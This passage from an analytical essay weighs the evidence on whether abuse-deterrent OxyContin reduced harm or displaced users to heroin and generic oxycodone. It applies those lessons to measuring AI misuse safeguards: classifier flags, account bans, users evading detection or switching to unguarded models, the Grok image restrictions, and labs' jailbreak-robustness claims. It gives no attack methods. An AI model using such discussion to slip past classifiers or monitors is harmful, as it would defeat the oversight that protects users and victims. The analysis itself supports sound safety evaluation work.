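The third study covered 308,465 calls about intentional opioid exposure that US poison centres received before and after the change. The rate of calls about OxyContin fell by up to 28% immediately after the change. The centres in the network serve more than 90% of the population and receive calls about people who never enter treatment.

The FDA was not persuaded that the tablet's design had caused the fall, because opioid abuse was declining more broadly. RADARS System's *Fourth Quarter 2013 Technical Report* (2013), from the network that collects these calls, had already found that mentions of all opioids in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled class of medicines in the United States, were falling. The network thought this could mean that people who had abused OxyContin were not moving to other opioids in that class. But mentions could also have fallen because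 something unrelated to the tablet was reducing the abuse of all these opioids, or because people were leaving prescription pills for heroin, and the calls alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Calls also miss the worst cases. According to the FDA's 2017 paper, probably only a small fraction of overdoses lead to a call, and a call is unlikely when a person dies quickly and alone. If people moved to a deadlier drug, some overdoses that used to lead to a call would be recorded only on a death certificate.

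### Overdoses among insured patients

Only the fourth study, *An Evaluation of the Effect of the OxyContin® Reformulation* (Beachler, Hall and colleagues, 2022), measured overdoses directly. It used data from July 2008 to September 2015 from three national insurance databases linked to death records. It followed 297,836 people who had received OxyContin and 659,673 who had received slow-release morphine, fentanyl patches or methadone.

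They compared changes over time instead of comparing the drugs directly. Suppose overdoses among OxyContin patients fall from 10 to 8 per thousand, a ratio of 0.8, while overdoses among the other patients fall from 10 to 9, a ratio of 0.9. Dividing 0.9 by 0.8 gives about 1.13, and anything above 1 means OxyContin patients improved more. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows for OxyContin patients having been at higher or lower risk all along. It assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

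The real ratios were between 0.90 and 1.05 for patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and between 1.10 and 1.22 for those with commercial insurance. Beachler and colleagues concluded that they had found no overall effect. When they looked only at periods in which patients took a single opioid, the commercial ratios rose to between 1.64 and 1.85. That would mean a rate 39% to 46% lower than if OxyContin patients had followed the comparators' trend. This is a large difference, though Beachler and colleagues call it modest. But the Medicaid ratios for single-opioid periods were only 1.06 to 1.30, so the result is better treated as a reason for another study than as a finding.

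This study could easily have missed a benefit. It followed people with their own prescriptions, most of whom presumably swallowed their tablets, and the new design doesn't protect people who do that. Anyone who bought OxyContin from a dealer would not be counted as an OxyContin patient. Insurance records also don't show which opioid caused an overdose, except for methadone. By 2017 the FDA had decided that claims data alone could not settle the question. So the study is weak evidence that the tablet prevented no overdoses, but Purdue had no better study to show that it prevented any.

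Later work has not changed this conclusion. *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018* found no notable relationship between abuse-deterrent opioids and overdose over six months. Patients on these opioids were less likely to be diagnosed with opioid use disorder in the first six weeks, but more likely after that.

### The votes and Purdue's defence

On September 10 and 11, 2020, Purdue's experts and FDA epidemiologists each presented the four studies to the agency's outside advisers, according to the agenda in the FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020). The advisers then voted on whether the new tablet had meaningfully reduced three outcomes, and Brillient's FDA-commissioned *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023) reports the results.

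| Did the new tablet meaningfully reduce this? | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of OxyContin by routes other than swallowing | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Abuse of OxyContin overall | 2 | 26 | 0 |
| Opioid overdose | 1 | 26 | 1 |

Most of those who voted yes on snorting and injecting cited the study of 66,897 assessments, but few rated the evidence as better than moderate. Lewis Nelson of Rutgers University told the meeting that the quality of the evidence was "fairly poor" overall, and that it is hard to isolate the cause of an overdose because many overdoses involve several drugs.

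Purdue's representatives called the new tablet a "meaningful incremental improvement", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). The company argued that it had designed the tablet to be hard to snort and inject, not to stop people from swallowing it. According to the published study, nobody expected the change to reduce opioid abuse as a whole. That is a fair answer to people who blame the tablet's design for failing to end the opioid crisis, but the advisers had voted on overall abuse of OxyContin, not of all opioids. If fewer people snort a drug but more swallow it, its maker can't claim to have reduced abuse of that drug.

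Purdue's researchers also argued that several imperfect studies can support one another if each has different flaws. That is generally true, but the three studies of abuse shared an important flaw, because they all covered years in which the authorities were trying to reduce opioid abuse by other means. Those efforts could have produced all three results, which makes the agreement between the studies much less reassuring.

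### Why the answer took ten years

Purdue had results long before 2020. It filed the label application that it later withdrew in October 2014, and Brillient recounts that Purdue withdrew it after receiving the FDA's briefing papers for the agency's advisers in June 2015. The advisers' meeting was cancelled, so the studies were not discussed in public. In March 2016 the FDA wrote to Purdue listing the studies it now required. Citeline's *Where Is OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Data?* reports that FDA advisers were still asking for the evidence in November 2018, at a meeting on other business. The last of the required studies arrived in September 2019.

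Part of the delay was scientific. The FDA acknowledged in 2017 that researchers were still developing standard methods, and two years later Radin said the agency had not settled on definitive ones. But the main treatment-centre study used data that ended in December 2014, and the insurance data ended in September 2015, so the delay did not come from waiting for more cases of abuse. If the FDA had fixed the data sources, comparators and a deadline in 2010, it could probably have had much the same evidence four years earlier. One adviser, Jon Zibbell, complained that "we had a bunch of years for this". *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (Wolfe, 2020), Public Citizen's testimony to the meeting, called the delay inexcusable.

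### What a count of flags measures

AI developers should be able to learn much faster, because they hold records of what their users did. They also need to, since a model may be on sale for only months before a newer one replaces it. Their routine figures include banned accounts, blocked requests, the share of conversations that classifiers flag, and reports to child-protection bodies. All of these depend on what the company *detected*, so they can change even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

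Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 80% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones.

| What happens | Harmful conversations | Conversations flagged | Change in flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10,790 | |
| Misuse falls by half | 500 | 10,395 | −4% |
| A new disguise lets users avoid half of the detection | 1,000 | 10,390 | −4% |
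| The developer halves the false alarms | 1,000 | 5,795 | −46% |

A great success and a serious failure produce almost the same number of flags, and the biggest drop comes from a change that doesn't affect misuse at all. This happens because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so false alarms make up 93% of the flags at the start. For example, Anthropic's rewritten biology classifier cut diverted requests by about 85%, but that drop isn't evidence that fewer people are asking about weapons.

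The number of reports to child-protection bodies can also change when misuse doesn't. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. A company's total will jump if it begins to accept images, or to scan more of them, even if its users behave as before.

### Bans that fail produce more bans

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in half a year, but that count is hard to interpret. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or more customers. For example, if a service's accounts double and its bans rise by half, bans per account fall by a quarter.

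The number of bans a developer can report also rises when bans fail to deter people. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service and the developer catches every account they open. If 10% of them come back after each ban, the developer will eventually ban about 1,100 accounts, compared with 10,000 if 90% come back each time. The total is the number of people divided by the share who give up after each ban.

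Readers can't tell from the 35,000 appeals, about one for every 20 bans, how many bans were mistakes, because some innocent users leave without appealing and some scammers appeal because they have nothing to lose. To interpret a ban count, readers would need the number of active accounts, the share of appeals that succeeded, and an estimate of how many banned users came back.

### Random samples and rare harm

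A developer can have a model grade a random sample of all conversations instead of relying on flags. The developer can protect users' privacy by having the model report only totals for each topic, so that no employee has to read the conversations. Grading a random sample can find misuse that the classifiers missed, provided the grading model detects it.

Random samples work well for measuring common misuse, such as scam messages, but badly for the rarest kinds. If one conversation in a million concerns a biological weapon, a sample of 100,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Finding none would still be consistent with a rate of up to about three in 100,000, thirty times the true rate. Harmless conversations that graders mislabeled as misuse would also far outnumber the few real cases.

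### Measuring before and after in the same way

When developers announce a new safeguard, they usually cite a test result as evidence, such as Anthropic's finding that a new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. No leading developer appears to have published a misuse rate measured the same way before and after adding a safeguard.

Misuse rates are hard to compare over time because developers also improve their detection. Suppose reviewers using an old grading model find 200 harmful conversations per million in May. In June, the developer adds a safeguard and adopts a better grading model, which finds 300 per million in July. If the old model finds only 150 per million in the July conversations, then misuse measured the same way fell by 25%, even though the reported rate rose by half.

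Running both graders for one month costs little, but a developer would need to decide before the launch what it will count. Anthropic, for example, keeps traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for only 30 days, so in December it could not grade a sample from May unless it had saved one.

Even a consistent measure can mislead if the safeguard changes who uses the product. Suppose a product receives 10,000 cybersecurity requests, 100 of them malicious, and a strict filter drives away the users behind 60% of the honest requests and 40% of the malicious ones. The malicious share rises from 1% to about 1.5%, although the number of malicious requests falls from 100 to 60. The number of malicious requests is the better measure here, for the same reason that dividing by prescriptions could hide a success for OxyContin.

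### Looking for a comparator

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are also one model with different safeguards. Only approved organisations can use Mythos, so comparing the two misuse rates directly would again mislead. Anthropic could still learn something by comparing changes in the rates, as Beachler and colleagues did with insured patients. If it tightened a classifier on Fable alone, and misuse then fell from 20 to 12 per million on Fable (a ratio of 0.6) and from 2 to 1.8 on Mythos (0.9), dividing 0.9 by 0.6 would give a ratio of 1.5 in the classifier's favour. This method accounts for fixed differences between the two groups of customers, but not for something new that affects only one of them, such as a new kind of scam that would never reach a hospital's research department. Mythos would also probably have too few cases for a precise answer.

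Using an older, less guarded model with similar customers as the comparator can exaggerate a safeguard's effect, because users can easily switch to the older model. Suppose each model has 100 cases of misuse a month. The developer strengthens the safeguards on the new one, and 40 cases move to the old one. The new model now has 60 cases and the old one 140. Misuse of the new model has fallen by 57% relative to the old one, but total misuse hasn't changed. The same thing would have happened in the treatment-centre data to the extent that people switched from OxyContin to ordinary oxycodone.

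Comparing different kinds of misuse on the same model may be more useful. A new classifier for biology should have no effect on romance scams. If biological misuse and romance scams both fall by a third in the same month, the cause is probably something else, such as a change in how the company counts misuse.

### Harm that outsiders count

Police forces, banks and security companies count harm without relying on an AI developer's detection. For cyberattacks, one such count is the number of software flaws that attackers have exploited. Its major advantage is that it covers attackers whichever AI model they use, and even if they use none.

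The drawback is that one company's safeguards may have little effect on the total. Abuse-deterrent pills made up only 1.8% of US opioid prescriptions in 2019, so even a perfect design could hardly have changed the national figures for that year. If a model plays a part in 5% of attacks and a new safeguard stops half of those, attacks fall by 2.5%, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the attackers switched to another model, the total would fall by less, or not at all.

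The share of known flaws that attackers exploit is also a poor measure, because AI tools now find so many flaws. If researchers find 50,000 flaws in one year and attackers exploit 600, the share is 1.2%. If researchers find 100,000 the next year and attackers exploit 900, the share drops to 0.9% even though the number of exploited flaws has risen by half.

Outside records could help more if developers matched them with their own. Suppose security companies investigate many break-ins and find that 50 involved a particular model, and the developer finds that it had already detected 30 of them. Its monitoring therefore catches about 60% of such attacks, and if it detected 300 that year, the true number was probably around 500. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. By repeating the estimate each year, a developer could tell whether a fall in detected attacks came from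 less misuse or from worse detection.

The estimate would probably be too low, because both the security company and the developer notice clumsy attacks more easily, and the most careful attackers would escape both. Investigators would also have to work quickly. A company may discover a break-in months after it happened, and by then a developer that keeps conversations for 30 days would have only the cases it had already found to match.

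## Natural experiments and the move to other products

A developer can estimate how much misuse it misses by matching its records against outside investigations, but it still won't know where people go when a safeguard stops them. Researchers have argued about the same question for opioid pills since the 1980s.

Talwin Nx was the first opioid redesigned to deter abuse in the United States. According to the timeline in *Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse*, the FDA approved the original Talwin in 1967 as a painkiller with no known potential for abuse, and the first reports of dependence came a year later. The federal government put Talwin under drug controls in 1979, after people began injecting it. Three years later its manufacturer, Sterling-Winthrop, added naloxone, an antagonist that can cause withdrawal symptoms in people used to opioids, as DiMario and colleagues explain.

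Arrests and emergency visits linked to Talwin then fell, just as cheaper heroin was spreading. Perhaps people were already switching to heroin and the new tablet made little difference. Or the tablet may have caused the switch, reducing Talwin abuse but not opioid abuse. Talwin arrests would fall either way. The 1979 controls may also have contributed.

A natural experiment might separate these explanations, which a before-and-after count can't do. It uses people's uneven exposure to a real event in place of random assignment. Purdue replaced the old OxyContin tablet nationwide in August 2010, but the change should have mattered far more in states where many people misused OxyContin than in states where few did.

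### Comparing states

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, built their study on that difference. A national household survey asks people whether they have taken OxyContin without a prescription or only for the feeling it caused, which the researchers call misuse. Between 2004 and 2009 the yearly rate ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Alpert and colleagues then used death certificates to follow heroin deaths in every state from 1999 to 2013. Their basic model is

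deaths in state s and year t = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) × M(s) + error

where M(s) is the state's misuse rate before the change. The term α(s) absorbs permanent differences between states, and γ(t) absorbs whatever happened nationwide in a given year, such as a fall in the price of heroin. That leaves δ(t), which measures how many more heroin deaths per 100,000 people a state had in year t, relative to 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse.

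δ stayed near zero until 2010 and rose afterwards, as we would expect if the new tablet led people to switch to heroin. Before 2010, a state's OxyContin misuse had almost no correlation with its heroin deaths (0.019). From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in the states with the most misuse than in the others, and the gap widened each year.

By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 and a 0.8-point larger fall in OxyContin misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives the study's main figure of 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point by which the new tablet reduced misuse.

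A percentage point is more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. For a more typical difference between states (one standard deviation), the estimate is 0.57 extra deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of about 1.06 before the change. The 3.1 also depends on the starting year. The fall is 0.8 points when measured from 2008 and 2009, but 0.4 points from either of the two earlier pairs of years, which would double the ratio.

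Alpert and colleagues also estimate that the new tablet may account for as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The national rate doubled in those years, but their model predicts a rise of only 21% in a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse. No state came close to zero misuse, so the calculation extends a straight line well beyond the data. The researchers acknowledge this, but people can easily drop the "as much as" when they repeat the number.

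The finding that heroin deaths rose more where OxyContin misuse had been common is better supported than the 80% figure. It holds when Florida, where police were closing pill mills at the time, is excluded. Misuse of painkillers in general does not predict the rise, heroin prices did not fall more in states with more OxyContin misuse, and cocaine deaths show no similar pattern. The result is weakest when misuse is measured only in 2008 and 2009, which halves the estimate to 1.26. Alpert and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in a single round of the survey.

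They found no net change in overdose deaths from all drugs. The estimates lean towards more deaths but are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm. This result supports only the claim that they found no evidence of lives saved, which is weaker than their conclusion that switching "completely unraveled the benefits".

### The month the trend changed

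In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested each month in the data as a possible turning point in the national trend to find the best fit. Shipments of oxycodone stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue changed the tablet, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. A general crackdown on painkillers is a less likely cause because none of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks turned downward in that quarter.

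Evans and colleagues also sorted states into four groups, according to whether heroin deaths and oxycodone consumption were above or below the median before the change. Heroin deaths had followed similar trends in all four groups until then. Afterward they rose in every group, but most in the states that had been high on both measures. This fits the idea that people switch more readily where a substitute is already on sale. They conclude that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death".

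The trend in the national death rate changed within weeks, which is a little surprising because it implies that many people changed drugs almost at once. Purdue had switched tablets without public notice, so users had no reason to stock up beforehand, but pharmacies were still selling the old ones. These made up 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions as late as January 2011 and presumably a good deal more in September 2010. The true turning point may have come a few months later than the best-fitting one.

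Some users did switch drugs, by their own accounts. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey by the researchers Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those, or about 23% of the sample, had gone to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs. That figure is probably too low for users as a whole, because the survey reached people who were in treatment, and someone who gave up drugs when the tablet changed would have had little reason to be there.

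### After fentanyl arrived

One hope was that the new tablet would eventually reduce deaths, even if existing users switched to heroin, because fewer people might start abusing OxyContin. Powell and Pacula (2021) looked for this effect in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* by extending the same comparison of states to 2017.

They found the reverse. Until 2016, heroin deaths kept rising faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. From 2013, deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids did the same, and much more steeply. Cocaine deaths followed, but almost all of the increase was in deaths that also involved a synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula argue that the new tablet sent customers to illegal dealers, and that the larger market gave suppliers a reason to introduce something cheaper and stronger, which they then mixed into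 other drugs.

They estimate that the change of tablet raised the national overdose rate by 1.7 deaths per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling it. First-time admissions to treatment, a rough measure of how many people were becoming dependent, also rose faster in the affected states, so there was no sign that fewer people were starting.

The 2017 figure is more doubtful than the 2013 one. It relies on the same hypothetical country without OxyContin misuse, where overdose deaths would have declined gradually after 2010, and Powell and Pacula concede that this decline may come from extrapolating too far. Over seven years, the two sets of states could also have come to differ in other ways. If fentanyl suppliers reached the high-misuse states first for an unrelated reason, such as an existing trafficking route, the model would wrongly attribute the resulting deaths to the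 tablet. The flat trends before 2010 support the comparison for the first few years, but they are weak evidence about the effect of fentanyl, which had barely arrived by then.

### The generic pills next door

These studies all concentrate on OxyContin and heroin, but OxyContin users in 2010 had a closer substitute in ordinary oxycodone, which contains the same opioid. Most of it was still easy to crush. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, could measure its sales because a court had released federal records of every pain pill sold in the United States from 2006 to 2014, including who made each one. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, but about 20% when pills are weighted by strength.

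Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas, which let them control for differences between state laws. After the change, OxyContin sales fell most and sales of other oxycodone rose most in areas where OxyContin misuse had been high. The rise replaced 55% of the lost OxyContin by one method and 68% by another. Sales records don't show whether the drugs went to pain patients or dealers' customers, but this is still the best measurement of displacement in the debate because it follows both products in the same places.

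They also found a benefit that nobody had reported. In areas where people misused a lot of generic oxycodone, OxyContin sales went up after the change. Doctors there may have been moving patients to the tablet that was harder to abuse.

When they left generic oxycodone out of the analysis, they found, like the earlier studies, more heroin deaths where OxyContin misuse had been high. When they included it, the link to OxyContin disappeared, and heroin deaths seemed to rise more in areas with more generic oxycodone. On this view, earlier researchers blamed OxyContin for a rise that happened wherever people misused oxycodone of any brand.

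The objection is serious but not conclusive. Places with a lot of OxyContin misuse also tended to have a lot of generic misuse, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. Zhang and Guth are also inconsistent about the generic pills. Their main results report that the link with heroin deaths never reached statistical significance, but their conclusion calls it significant after 2012. They had no direct measure of generic misuse, so they used survey answers about Percocet and two similar brands, on the reasonable but unproven assumption that people use those names for generic pills. With a more recent measure of OxyContin misuse, a link between OxyContin and heroin deaths reappeared at the state level.

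Zhang and Guth say their evidence "conclusively rejects" the idea that the new tablet was solely responsible for the heroin epidemic. Alpert and colleagues never claimed that it was, and Zhang and Guth accept that some users may have switched to heroin because of the tablet.

### Other causes of the heroin epidemic

Some researchers doubt that a tablet could have started the epidemic, because heroin use was already growing. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise in deaths from 2007, but reply that a slow rise does not explain a sharp turn in 2010. A large group of people was at risk. *Vital Signs*, a report on heroin users from 2002 to 2013, cites research in which people who had misused opioid painkillers started heroin at about 19 times the rate of those who had not. Many things besides a new tablet could have led them to start using heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on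 transitions from prescription opioids* (Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues, 2022) lists prescription monitoring, laws on pain clinics, limits on the length of prescriptions and action against doctors who prescribed too much.

Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, tested one rival explanation in West Virginia, which had the highest opioid prescribing rate of any state from 2006 to 2011. Most of the tablets shipped there were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone, not OxyContin. The researchers compared the arrival of the new OxyContin with the peak in shipments of all oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets to see which date better marked the start of the state's shift from prescription opioid deaths to heroin and fentanyl deaths. They allowed up to six months for either to have an effect.

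They scored each date by how well a trend that changes there fits the state's 9,419 opioid deaths from 2005 to 2020. Lower scores are better, and a difference of two or more counts as meaningful. These are the scores with a six-month delay:

| Date tested | Share of deaths involving prescription opioids | Share involving heroin or fentanyl |
|---|---|---|
| New OxyContin, third quarter of 2010 | −185.5 | −185.6 |
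| Peak in number of tablets, third quarter of 2011 | −188.6 | −189.4 |
| Peak in total strength of tablets, fourth quarter of 2012 | −178.3 | −180.7 |

Falling shipments fit the data slightly better than the new OxyContin when shipments are counted in tablets, but the new OxyContin fits better when they are counted by the amount of drug, and there is no obvious reason to prefer tablets. The dates are only a year apart, and a gradual shift could have had both causes. Lundstrom and colleagues also studied shares of deaths, so the share involving heroin or fentanyl could grow simply because fewer people were dying from pills. They acknowledge that their study design cannot establish cause. The study is still a useful warning about West Virginia, where OxyContin was a small part of the supply and anyone who disliked the new tablet had plenty of other pills to choose from.

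### Australia in 2014

The effect of a tamper-resistant drug is easier to isolate in Australia than in the United States. A tamper-resistant version of slow-release oxycodone went on sale in Australia in April 2014 and quickly replaced the old one. The Medical Republic's *Tamper-proof opioids* points out that few other policies affecting opioid use changed at the same time, whereas American authorities were introducing several.

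The main Australian study, *The effect of a potentially tamper-resistant oxycodone formulation on opioid use* (2018), combined sales and health records with surveys of people who inject drugs. It also followed a group of people who tampered with opioids, beginning before the drug was reformulated. Afterward, they tampered less with slow-release oxycodone, mainly by injecting it less, and the researchers found no evidence that they had switched to heroin or other drugs.

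Across the population, sales of the stronger slow-release tablets fell and sales of other oxycodone products rose. The researchers found no significant change in overdoses or in the number of people seeking help. They had no data on deaths, so the study can't be compared directly with the American ones. The drug company Mundipharma Australia paid for part of the study. The researchers also couldn't tell from sales totals whether the same people had switched from one product to the other. Schaffer, Buckley and colleagues (2018), in *Person-level changes in oxycodone use after the introduction of a tamper-resistant formulation*, noted that no definitive study had followed individuals to find out, and set out to do so with dispensing records.

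The same kind of tablet led to less tampering in both countries, but researchers found a move to heroin only in the United States. Heroin's availability is a likely reason for the difference, since Evans and colleagues found the sharpest rise in states that already had a heroin market. Judging by the American studies, the new OxyContin probably pushed some people to heroin and many more to ordinary oxycodone, but how many heroin deaths it caused is unsettled. No natural experiment in either country has found a fall in total overdoses, which agrees with the postmarket studies that the FDA's advisers reviewed in 2020.

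### What is known about AI users who switch

For AI models, the evidence of displacement comes from individual cases. The best example is the campaign against Japan's prime minister, which seems to have gone ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. But OpenAI could not tell whether the people behind it had used another model or planned it themselves. The propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models was closer to combining tools than to switching from one to another.

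Both cases came to light because the users came back to ChatGPT, so a developer's records are worst at measuring displacement when users switch to other products and do not return. A developer also cannot work out from its ban count how many people switched, because it no longer sees activity from an account after banning it.

Open-weight models widen the gap because no company can see what people ask them. Their safeguards are easier to defeat, which makes them an obvious choice for people another model has refused, but nobody has counted how many people switched to them after a refusal.

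Opioid researchers could also use death certificates, which can list the drugs in a person's body regardless of who sold them. AI researchers lack a comparable record because a scam message carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it, or whether any model did.

### How much switching matters

Displacement reduces the value of a safeguard, but by how much depends on two numbers. One is the share of deterred users who switch, s. The other is how much harm each of them does with the substitute, compared with the original product, k. If the safeguard drives away people who were causing 100 units of harm, 100 × s × k units remain. With invented numbers:

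| Share who switch (s) | Harm with the substitute, relative to the original (k) | Harm remaining out of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 20 | −80% |
| 80% | 1 | 80 | −20% |
| 80% | 1.5 | 120 | +20% |
| 30% | 4 | 120 | +20% |

The last row resembles the outcome that critics of the new OxyContin fear, in which most people do not switch but the substitute is so much deadlier that total harm still rises. In the first row, which is the hopeful case for AI, most users switch to a model that helps them much less.

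That makes the gap in ability between models very important. Heroin and fentanyl were stronger than the pills they replaced, but if the strongest AI models are also the best guarded, a person who leaves one gets something weaker. For a difficult task such as developing a weapon, the difference could decide whether they succeed. It hardly matters for scam messages, because an old model writes them well enough. Less guarded rivals can also catch up within months, so k may rise towards 1 without any change in the safeguard.

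Switching is much easier with AI than with opioids. Moving from OxyContin to heroin meant finding a dealer, risking arrest and often learning to inject, whereas a chatbot user can copy the same request into another chatbot. Many already have accounts with several companies. Based on ease of switching alone, s should be higher for AI than for opioids, at least among people with a definite purpose.

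Demand, by contrast, makes many AI users less likely to switch. Someone dependent on opioids faces withdrawal if they stop, so they need the drug every day, however the tablet is made. Few people need an AI model's help in that way. A teenager who asks for something harmful out of curiosity may forget about it after one refusal, just as many of the men on the decoy websites turned back after a single warning. But a professional fraudster wants money and will compare the remaining ways of getting it. So a safeguard on a popular product may stop many casual users but hardly any of the people who do most of the harm. If a tenth of the users cause nine-tenths of the harm and only they switch, s is 10% by headcount but 90% by harm, and the formula should use the second figure.

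The fentanyl studies also raise the possibility that a safeguard can enlarge the market for its own substitutes. If safeguards block enough criminals who are willing to pay, someone may find it profitable to sell them access to an unguarded model, with instructions and customer support. The comparison is imperfect, because fentanyl killed people who couldn't tell what they were buying, while customers of an illicit chatbot are more likely to be cheated than physically harmed. But Powell and Pacula's results are a reason to keep measuring after the first year, since the effect on total deaths that researchers could not detect in 2013 looked very large by 2017.

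Developers can reduce displacement by acting together. Zhang and Guth describe the new OxyContin as a partial intervention, because most oxycodone stayed easy to crush. A classifier on one company's model is partial in the same way. If the leading companies all blocked the same kind of request, users would lose the easiest substitutes and have to switch to weaker or less convenient ones. They could still use open-weight models, unless developers had removed the dangerous knowledge before releasing them.

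### Natural experiments with models

AI developers often know the exact hour a safeguard took effect, which gives them a better start than the opioid researchers had. They also need exposure to the safeguard to vary between groups, and it could vary between countries. Suppose two countries each record 100,000 scams a year, and scammers use one company's model for 20% of the scams in the first country and 2% in the second. The company then introduces a classifier that shuts the scammers out.

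| What the scammers do | Scams in the first country | Scams in the second country |
|---|---|---|
| All give up | 80,000 | 98,000 |
| Half move to another model | 90,000 | 99,000 |
| All move to another model | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The difference between the two countries would indicate how many scammers had moved to other products, even if scams were rising everywhere for other reasons. The comparison works only if police or banks count scams consistently in both countries and someone can estimate how much scammers in each country used the model beforehand. That estimate could come from a sample of the company's conversations.

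The dispute over generic oxycodone suggests that a study of one company's new classifier needs usage figures for all the main models, just as Zhang and Guth needed sales figures for every brand. People in a country that uses one chatbot heavily probably use its rivals heavily as well, so a researcher who measures exposure to only one company's model may credit its classifier with a change that a rival caused.

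Rivals' records would be more direct evidence. If the number of fraud attempts on a second company's model jumped in the week after the first company's classifier went live, and attempts at unrelated misuse did not, displacement would be the natural explanation. Evans and colleagues used the other seven opioids in a similar way. The companies would have to share weekly counts, made with the same detection methods throughout, but not anyone's conversations.

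Researchers could also ask the users, as Cicero and Ellis did. For example, they could ask people convicted of online fraud what they did when a model refused them. This would be a poor sample of everyone a safeguard stops, because it would leave out people who gave up and committed no fraud. The answers could still show which substitutes people choose and how long they take to find them.

### The restrictions on Grok

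In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok after users had made sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The restriction is a useful natural experiment because Grok answers requests in public on the social network X, so outsiders can count the pictures it posts there without relying on xAI's detection.

Counting those pictures before and after the restrictions can measure how much of this abuse continued in public on X, but it can't by itself show that people stopped making them. Some people may have moved to private conversations with Grok, which would be a route shift, and others to a different company's image editor or an app built for undressing people in photographs. It makes little difference to the victim which tool produced the picture.

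Timing can also make the restrictions look more effective than they were. Companies tend to restrict a feature when complaints peak, and a craze usually fades after its peak anyway, so some of any fall in January would probably have happened without the restrictions. If the restrictions reached some countries or groups of users later than others, comparing them would help to separate the effect of the restrictions from the craze's natural decline.

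Testers who ask Grok for a forbidden picture after the change learn only whether the restriction works. If Grok still produces it, the property claim fails and there is little displacement to look for, because users had no need to leave. If Grok refuses every time, it becomes more important to find out where users went.

To answer it, researchers would need figures for the other tools over the same weeks, such as visits to undressing apps and the number of sexualised pictures made with rival image editors. Victims' reports to the police and helplines would be better still, since a victim can report a picture without knowing which tool made it. The reports would have to cover several months on either side of January, because news coverage of Grok may itself have encouraged more victims to come forward.

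## What AI labs now claim and what they are required to show

For most safeguards, outsiders know only what the developer publishes, and the developer chooses both the tests and how to describe them. The pictures that Grok posts on X are an exception, because anyone can count them.

### The wording of current claims

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes several claims about misuse. It came out on September 3 with GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI describes its defences against cyberattacks in a separate account of how it prepared Astra for release. They combine refusals, classifiers, later searches for abuse and action against the people behind it. Anthropic made comparable claims when it launched Fable 5 and in its risk reports.

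The table shows how far the evidence for each claim extends through the four links: property, effort, giving up and total harm.

| Claim | Evidence cited | Link reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Offline tests, and jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders | Property, and perhaps effort |
| OpenAI: Astra "responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests" | Requests taken from real use and from human red-teaming | Property |
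| OpenAI: "we have strengthened our cyber safeguards with each successive launch" | New components, such as additional classifiers, and tests | Property |
| Anthropic: cooperation with misuse and other misaligned behaviour "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8" | An automated assessment of Mythos 5 | Property |
| Anthropic: its models add a "low" level of catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons | Red-teaming, searches for public jailbreaks, and judgment | Total harm, by argument and not by counting |

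OpenAI names the model it used for comparison and explains the basis for its jailbreak claim, so readers shouldn't mistake the claim for a finding about what users did. But the overview gives no figure for the improvement or for the hours testers needed, so a reader can't tell whether "significantly" means twice the effort or twenty times. OpenAI also checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. This check is useful, but it shows only that the company fixed known weaknesses. New rounds of automated attacks provide better evidence about unknown weaknesses.

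A more robust model can still lead to more harm if it is also more capable. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Suppose attackers get past Astra's safeguards half as often as they got past Sol's, but do three times as much damage when they succeed. Expected harm then rises by 50%, even though the claim about robustness is true.

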